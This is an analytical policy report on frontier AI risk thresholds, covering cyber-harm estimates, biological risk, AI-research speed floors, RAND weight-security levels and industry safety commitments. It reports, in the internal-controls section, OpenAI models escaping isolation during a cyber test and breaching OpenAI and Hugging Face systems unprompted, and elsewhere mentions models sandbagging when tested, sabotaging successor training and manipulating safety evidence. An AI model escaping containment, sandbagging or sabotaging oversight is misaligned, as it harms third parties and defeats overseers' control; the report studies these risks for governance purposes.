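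Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how much harm public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 20 per cent to the number of attempts, or 16 million, and 12 per cent of these succeed, resulting in 1.92 million additional successes and $19.2 billion of additional harm.

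This calculation leaves the original 80 million attempts unchanged. If existing criminals also used the model and their success rate rose to 12 per cent, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, and ransomware against smaller companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
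| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and on software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | About $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from the first two rows, which mostly cover high-volume crime. Mythos Preview was unusual because it could carry out a long intrusion without human help, and that ability matters mainly in the third row.

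### How far access would have to fall

How much damage a model does depends heavily on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues therefore assign each release condition an exposure relative to public access. Open weights have twice the exposure of public access, because anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and build the model into other tools. Exposure under vetted access depends on the attacker, because low-skilled fraudsters rarely pass identity checks but a government's agents can pose as legitimate customers.

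| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to zero | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point for acceptable harm. This is the damage figure in a Californian law, but the law concerns a single incident and their own figure is a year's total. To stay under the reference, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would create ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). By these figures, vetting would reduce exposure enough, but safety filters would fall far short.

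The 1.5 per cent figure includes no safety buffer. If cybercrime without AI is really $1 trillion a year, exposure must fall to about 0.7 per cent. Vetted access would still pass, but its $0.63 billion of added harm would be within a factor of two of the limit.

A limit also has to specify whether it covers one model or the whole industry. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket-launch regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If five developers had to share the $1 billion limit equally, each could add $200 million of harm. Exposure would then have to fall to 0.3 per cent, and vetted access would not meet the limit. Adding up the harm from each developer's models overstates the total, though, if criminals switch between models without attacking more often.

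### How much depends on guesswork

The only inputs with much outside evidence behind them are the total for cybercrime and the models' scores on a simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues supplied the rest themselves, including the division among kinds of attack, the increase in attempts and every exposure figure. They call these values illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions. Because they chose the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion, the large share attributed to high-volume crime is an assumption.

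The score on the simulated attack is also a doubtful guide to real success rates, because nobody defends the simulated network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, so the calculation gives its added attacks on large companies a 60 per cent chance of success. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps in such an attack and got 8.4 per cent. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. With the lower figure, the third row of the harm table falls from $18 billion to $2.5 billion and the total falls to $52.4 billion.

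They are confident only that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. With the lowest baseline, $100 billion, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. If defenders used AI to cancel all the added harm in the first two rows, $18.25 billion would remain.

The conclusion holds under each of these changes separately but not under all of them together. Combining the lowest baseline, complete success for defenders against high-volume crime, and the 8.4 per cent success rate reduces the added harm to about $0.55 billion. This combination is unlikely, but the conclusion is less secure than it appears when each change is tested separately.

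The choice of reference also explains much of the apparent robustness. One billion dollars is 0.2 per cent of the baseline, so the harm from almost any widely available tool that noticeably helps criminals would exceed it. The calculation also leaves out the existing cybercrime that AI helps defenders prevent. If AI reduced existing cybercrime by 14 per cent, that would offset the whole $67.9 billion. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much release conditions matter than of whether a model does more harm than good.

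### The proposed trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose several levels for cyberattacks but specify only the lowest exactly. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes an entire simulated attack built by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and testers must use the same software around the model each time. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack and take control of the entire network.

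This trigger does not come from the harm estimate. According to Anterola and colleagues, a model that never completed the simulation would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year by helping with phishing and fraud. Completing the simulation in six of ten attempts, rather than none, raises the total by only about a third. A trigger set at $1 billion of harm would have applied to much weaker models, including some that companies had already released to the public.

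Anterola and colleagues accept that their trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. They justify it by a visible change in ability, since no model before 2026 had completed the simulation. They also argue that a threshold of any success at all is harder to dispute than a particular success rate, such as 5 per cent. These are good reasons for a warning line, but they are the kind of judgements about capability that companies already make.

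Because of this mismatch, surveys of cybercrime victims can also test the estimate. An extra $49.9 billion of harm from models that could not complete the simulation would be a 10 per cent rise in world cybercrime. If the surveys find no such rise, the guesses are too high. If they find one, the public has been living with far more than $1 billion of added harm and may not choose $1 billion as its limit.

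### How many runs are enough?

To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues apply the trigger when the exact lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero. This bound is roughly the smallest true success rate that fits the observed results.

That does not solve the problem, because a single success rules out a true success rate of zero, however many runs there were. One success in ten runs gives a 95 per cent lower bound of about 0.25 per cent, and two give about 2.5 per cent. In practice, one success is enough to meet the rule, so the number of runs largely determines whether a weak model is caught.

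| True success rate | At least one success in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 20 runs | In 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 23 per cent chance in five, so a developer that wanted to avoid crossing it would do fewer runs. Anterola and colleagues require developers to fix the number of runs in advance but do not propose a number. The rule would have to require 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching this model.

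A regulator could instead require the lower bound to exceed a positive figure. If that figure were 5 per cent, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs. A single success would decide whether GPT-5.5 met the requirement, since Anterola and colleagues give its score as two in ten, while AISI reported three. More runs would make the result steadier, since 20 successes in 100 give a lower bound of almost 13 per cent.

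Counting a single success is still defensible, because an attacker can keep trying. With a 5 per cent success rate, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts. But the rule must set a large enough number of runs. It must also set the computing budget, because models do better as their token limit rises, by up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

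Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a borderline case in July 2026. In a joint test, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it completed the simulation once in ten runs (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Under the proposed rule, that one success would have been enough to meet the threshold. But if the model's true success rate was 10 per cent, there was a 35 per cent chance that it would have failed all ten runs.

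Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights. If the model's 10 per cent score replaces the 60 per cent in the harm calculation and open weights double the exposure, the added harm is about $106 billion a year. Mythos Preview is more capable of carrying out attacks, but the estimate for it under vetted access is $0.32 billion. The exposure figures are guesses, but the ranking would hold even if they were far off. Common levels based only on test scores would put the two models in the wrong order.

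The most capable models have since far exceeded the trigger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved it in every completed run. The lowest level no longer separates them from much weaker models such as Kimi K3, so any practical scheme would need the higher levels that Anterola and colleagues have only outlined.

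### Why biological risk has no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of succeeding at each one.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the stage matters. Suppose an attacker has a 40 per cent chance of forming a workable plan and a 1 per cent chance of completing the practical work. The overall chance is 0.4 per cent. If AI doubles the chance of a workable plan to 80 per cent, the overall chance doubles to 0.8 per cent, but better planning can then add little more. If AI instead raises the chance of practical success from 1 to 10 per cent, the overall chance rises tenfold, to 4 per cent.

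Tests show the largest gains in planning and background knowledge, where many models already score close to the maximum. Practical skills and physical obstacles still limit attackers. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on these barriers for long, because automated laboratories and specialised design software are weakening them. Multiplying a single probability of success for each stage also understates the danger if an attacker who fails at one stage can try a different route.

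No one can fill in the formula with observed figures, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is no useful count of attempts, success rate or typical number of casualties. A bad estimate for biology could therefore stand indefinitely, whereas one for cybersecurity will eventually conflict with reports of real attacks.

Experiments provide only part of what is missing. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared teams planning an attack with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their plans. In Anthropic's later trials, participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the twofold threshold the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results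 were reported without confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. A model may also underperform when it detects a test, which would make it look safer than it is.

Anterola and colleagues looked for an independently validated test that covers an attack from beginning to end and that current models have not mastered, but found none. The similar wording of the companies' thresholds cannot substitute for such a test. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, read literally, its threshold for novel weapons covered help that "many models already" provide.

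Anterola and colleagues describe a numerical trigger. Panels of experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each stage and how uncertain they are. A computer would then combine these estimates in many simulated cases. The trigger would apply if, at the 90th percentile of those cases, AI raised the overall chance of success by more than a preset limit, perhaps twofold, and if the gains were concentrated in the practical stages.

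Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to different assessors, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total towards the result they want. But even honest and careful assessors would be estimating events that have not happened. Under the Oxford ranking, biological weapons should for now be assessed with scenarios rather than numbers.

### A floor based on the speed of progress

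For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues infer a level from the leading companies' existing thresholds instead of estimating harm. They do this because there is no precedent to work from, and because faster progress could worsen every other danger by giving defenders less time. A model crosses the resulting floor if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

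The fivefold figure is OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues take Anthropic's doubling to mean double speed for a year, which would put a company 12 months ahead of the trend. At five times the usual speed, a company gains four extra months of progress every month, so it is 12 months ahead after three months. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either.

However, the two thresholds match only at those durations. A company that worked at three times the trend for a year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice as much as either threshold implies, without ever crossing the common floor.

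Anterola and colleagues measure speed with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many separate tests. They divide the gain between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compare the result with the company's earlier trend. The trend must come from a fixed period, because steady acceleration would raise a moving trend each year and the company might never appear to exceed it.

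They tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview:

| Comparison | Gain in score | Days | Points per year | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Neither comparison reaches five, and the second covers less than the required three months. But the first is well above Anthropic's doubling. The company gained 16 points in 134 days, when the old trend would have given about 6, which put it about seven months ahead of that trend. If it continued at that pace for a year, it would pass the 12 additional months that both companies' thresholds imply but remain below the floor of five.

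These numbers are approximate because Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart in Anthropic's report, and Anthropic used a different selection of tests from Epoch AI's. The floor leaves a wide margin for such errors, because a company would have to gain about 20 points in three months, compared with 4 on the trend.

A larger problem is that the test measures the speed of progress but not its cause. A company could speed up by buying more computing power, with little help from AI. Data on computing use and staffing could help show whether AI was responsible. Anterola and colleagues also argue that very fast progress may deserve stronger safeguards whatever its source. This is persuasive if the worry is that defenders will fall behind, but less so if the worry is that AI systems will take over the research.

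The test also lags, because a new model's score reflects research that people and older models did before it existed. By the time a company crosses the floor, it has made at least 15 months of ordinary progress in three months, and its newest model has only begun to contribute. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason for every company to accept the floor. It is also a reason for companies to strengthen safeguards before they reach it.

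## What measures should each level require?

A threshold matters because it determines what a developer must do once a model reaches it. The available measures act at different points, and some fail if others are missing.

Some measures limit what a model will do. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers as a second barrier. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for a classifier that scores an answer while the model is writing it, so the company can step in before the answer is complete. In a slower check afterwards, a small model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a larger model. Other measures apply to users. Anthropic planned to relax its filters for some organisations after assessing how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was.

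METR points out that these measures work only while the developer alone holds the model's weights. Developers therefore also need security against theft, including by their own staff. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, nobody would have permanent access to the weights, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

Internal controls must also cover the AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models got past the controls isolating them during a cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate measures for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*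 (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. An outsider could test that figure, but it excludes the time staff or software need to notice a problem and give the instruction.

Two further measures are outside review, which tests whether the other safeguards work, and delay, which is what remains if they do not.

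### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the most widely used scale for protecting weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
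| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for finding flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
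| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company therefore cannot get from SL3 to SL4 just by applying the same measures more thoroughly.

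One SL4 measure limits outgoing data. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and each server can send out only 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 200 days to copy the weights through one server, but the server could still send more than a billion words of ordinary text each day. A thief who controlled 100 servers could finish in two days, which is one reason SL4 also requires other layers of protection. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are effective and how much they would hamper legitimate use.

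The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how to stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offers its lists of measures as a guide, not a compliance standard, so a framework that requires "SL4" adopts a goal that experts accept, along with measures they dispute.

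Protecting the weights does not protect research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five parallel levels for these methods, because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A state with enough computing power could use stolen methods to help train its own model.

Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels. According to METR's comparison, the company recommends SL2 for models that help with known weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that automate it. SL2 looks low for weapons, since by RAND's definitions it can't stop well-resourced terrorist groups.

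### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Its July 2026 policy covers four thresholds, three of which concern known weapons, novel weapons and automated AI research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceive well enough that they could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to AI systems inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors.

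| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous by using the model or stealing its weights. This probably requires limits that are hard to evade, or fast detection of misuse, and precautions against opportunistic theft |
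| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them | Make the same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| AI systems that could commit sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue strongly that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially likelier. As risk grows, this will probably require restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the systems do not tend to deceive |
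| Automated AI research | Pursue ambitious security research; log all critical development work and search the logs with AI; test models' alignment; find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do; publish risk reports with outside review | Argue strongly that neither state-backed users nor any insider could use the models to cause catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to do so themselves. This probably requires security near SL4 |

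The middle column mostly describes work that Anthropic will do, while the right-hand column describes results. The two differ most on sabotage, where Anthropic plans to report on the risk and could carry out that plan in full even if the report showed that the risk was high. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations on sabotage and known weapons. It gives no such expectation for novel weapons, and for automated research it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

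The gap in security is clearest for novel weapons. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR quotes, ASL-3 is designed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and states that use broad, untargeted techniques. It is not designed to stop a state that targets Anthropic specifically, which is roughly where SL4 begins. Yet the threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams, so Anthropic has promised protections built mainly against attackers weaker than the ones it associates with this danger.

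Anthropic says it cannot commit by itself to the measures in the industry-wide column, because a careful company that stops may be overtaken. This argument is more convincing for misuse than for theft, because an attacker who wants to misuse a model can switch to a laxer company's. A state that wants the most capable model has to steal it from whoever holds it. If that is Anthropic, SL4 would protect the public whatever its competitors did. The benefit would shrink if a competitor with weaker security had a model almost as good.

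The recommended security also depends on politics. Anthropic would base it on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If several powerful states accepted common rules, developers under those rules would no longer have to guard against theft by one another, and the necessary level of security could fall.

### A list, an outcome or an argument

For protecting model weights, Anthropic listed planned, non-binding controls in October 2024, set an outcome to achieve in its 2025 policy, and now recommends providing an argument.

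| | List of controls | Outcome | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Grant access to the weights only temporarily, after a hardware key check, a stated reason and a colleague's approval | Be highly protected against theft by most attackers | Show that theft will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| How an outsider could check | Inspect settings and access records | Hire skilled attackers to try | Read the full evidence and look for gaps |
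| How a developer could game it | Approve requests without reading them, or keep a less secure copy elsewhere | Choose weak testers, or shorten the list of attackers | Choose convenient assumptions, or leave out awkward evidence |
| How it goes stale | Attackers find a route that the list omits | Old test results stop reflecting what attackers can do | The model or the attackers outgrow the assumptions |

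A list of measures is the easiest to audit and makes companies easy to compare. Its weakness is that attackers need only one way in. RAND warns that money spent on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, and that an extra, poorly protected copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise thorough system. It also warns that a prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular needs, while a flexible one can leave it insecure even if it follows the instructions.

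A required outcome is closer to what the public cares about, but harder to verify. If hired attackers make ten independent attempts and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Few hired attackers also have the tools of a leading state. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security because, according to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

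Developers can also make an outcome easier to reach by redefining it. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard must stop. It reasoned that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen if people bypassed the filters than if someone stole the model. This is plausible, but an outside auditor using the revised standard would no longer have tested Anthropic's defenses against those insiders.

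A model can meet a numerical outcome despite serious failures if the measure counts every failure equally. METR quotes a rule under which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model could pass while answering the four most dangerous questions out of 100. A better rule would give more weight to the most dangerous questions.

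An argument can cover whatever combination of safeguards a company uses, and others can challenge its reasoning. OpenAI is moving toward this approach for training as well as release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls complete safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

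The value of an argument depends on who judges it. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version omits information needed to assess the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in other cases. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and are free to publish their disagreements. But Anthropic chooses them, with the trust's approval, and they cannot block a model. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and reviewers would then also have to consider whether those systems had manipulated it.

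A framework could combine several forms of requirement. It could specify the attackers a developer must keep out, require the SL1 and SL2 controls that experts already agree on, and ask the developer for an argument about everything above SL2. Inspectors would have definite controls to check, and the argument would let developers use better methods where experts still disagree.

### What companies cannot supply alone

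Developers can write filters, vet customers and restrict their own staff, but the higher security levels require more. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary hardware at critical points, which may mean changing how data centres are built. RAND also calls for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it but was not ready for production in 2024. SL4 includes vetting a company's investors as well.

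RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving all of it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. Nevo, who led the RAND study, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements for AI data centres. Anthropic had launched ambitious security research projects by April 2026.

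Companies may still be far from the highest security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, since companies do not publish their levels.

If a framework requires SL5 for a certain ability and nobody can provide it, the requirement amounts to a ban on models with that ability. A legislature might want such a ban, but it should choose one openly. A company whose own framework sets a requirement it can't meet will be tempted to turn it into a recommendation. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for automated research but says the whole field must adopt it.

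Governments could supply some of what is missing, including threat intelligence, research funding and legal force. OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure their systems. A later RAND report, which draws on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, finds that a security regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. A company can write its own requirements, but it is least able to enforce them against the people who run it. Anthropic recommends controls on automated research that even a chief executive could not bypass, but its own chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether its risk assessments are adequate.

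### When developers promise to stop

If a developer cannot put the required safeguards in place, the remaining measure is to delay or halt. Some frameworks have separate conditions for stopping development, because even an unreleased model can be dangerous. The table summarises the policies METR compared in December 2025, except Anthropic's, which has since changed.

| Developer | When it withholds release | When it stops development |
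|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model is High and safeguards do not yet reduce the risk enough | A model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | It does not judge the remaining risk acceptable | Same condition |
| Meta | A model significantly helps with a catastrophic scenario | A model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
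| Microsoft | It finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough | Same condition |
| G42 | It cannot provide the required protection against misuse | It cannot provide the required security |
| Amazon | A model crosses a threshold and safeguards are inadequate | None |
| xAI | A model fails set limits on restricted answers or dishonesty | None |
| Naver | Safeguards have not proved effective | None |
| Magic | None | Its tests for dangerous abilities are not ready when a model passes a set coding score, or, in the worst case, a model crosses a "red line" |
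| NVIDIA | None | "When necessary" |
| Cohere | None | None |

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, matches the remedy to the failure most clearly, because it restricts release if its filters are weak and pauses development if its security is weak. Other companies' conditions leave more room to continue. Meta's condition includes the word "uniquely", which could allow it to continue if another tool already made the same attack possible. Google DeepMind can judge its security adequate if it matches what protects similar models elsewhere, even if that protection is poor. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

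Anthropic's 2025 policy was more drastic. If the company could not protect a model that needed ASL-3 protections, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training of equally capable models until their security was sufficient. Anthropic's current promises to delay apply mainly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors are demonstrably careful, though it says it may also pause in other circumstances.

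OpenAI's condition for Critical models became relevant in August 2026. The company first paused some internal work on Astra to introduce stricter safeguards, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported, and within two weeks it announced a wider pause in frontier training. In 2025 it had left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified because it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Constantin reported that the update came after evidence that Astra was nearing it. Although the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to pause, outsiders could not yet learn from the framework what would justify resuming.

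## Could the industry agree on the levels by itself?

Developers already write their own levels, so agreeing among themselves might be the quickest way to set common ones. They have the models and the unpublished test results, employ many of the people who can interpret them, and can revise a rule in weeks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of keeping a promise and follow one approach in countries with different laws.

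Legislators have struggled to keep up with AI. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In a July essay, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had called for a US-led standards body, arguing that rapid progress requires testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces AI companies' later talks on such a body to this essay.

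The objection is that developers would be setting limits on their own products. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for government-defined levels, argues that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and too often put profit before safety. There is some evidence of commercial pressure. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and that executives pressed for faster testing. But OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September, at the height of competition with Anthropic and Google. Outsiders cannot tell in advance whether a company will be hasty or careful.

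Developers' expertise qualifies them to design the tests, but not to decide how much danger the public should accept. Developers' past promises show how far they have got with each task.

### Thresholds promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. Companies could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. They had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

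This is still the industry's most specific promise about levels, but it commits each company only to having thresholds of its own choosing.

METR's December 2025 comparison, published ten months after the deadline, covered twelve policies, all from Seoul signatories. By METR's count, nine of the 20 signatories had published capability thresholds and eight had published conditions for halting development. These counts may slightly understate compliance, since METR could have missed a policy and the Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold. Nobody had the power to penalise the companies missing from the comparison, which include IBM, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

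Still, the commitments probably did some good. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of this kind in 2023, and a shared deadline gave other companies a reason to write one, though it did little to make the frameworks alike.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies could most obviously agree on common levels through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the Forum published a report on risk categories and thresholds. The report described how companies set thresholds but did not commit the Forum's members to common ones. A year later, the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still differed.

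The Forum has done more to share information. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This is useful even without common levels, because a trick that gets past one company's filters may also work on another's. It is also easier for a company than adopting a competitor's threshold, which could oblige it to delay a product.

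### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, sent leaders to the lunch where the others agreed the text, but did not sign it.

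The industry can therefore move quickly. But the document is only one page long, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four points, under which each company will:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
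2. empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

These points name several dangers but no levels. They do not say which capability should trigger stronger safeguards, or when a company should stop.

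That omission limits what the audits can achieve. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose one company designs a filter to stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests and another designs one to stop 99.9 per cent. If both filters work as designed, both companies could pass, although the first filter lets through 100 times as many. Financial auditors avoid this problem because they check a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write.

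In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These standards could be the start of a common minimum if the companies published and compared them, but so far each company sets its own. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

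Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To police each other, the companies would need to see one another's results, but under the four points, the audit reports go to each company's own board committee.

Supporters see the accord as a first step. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. The accord's text allows that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised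 to. The outside audit may be the largest change for some signatories, since earlier safety frameworks often left outside review to the company's discretion.

### The Dumfries House Principles

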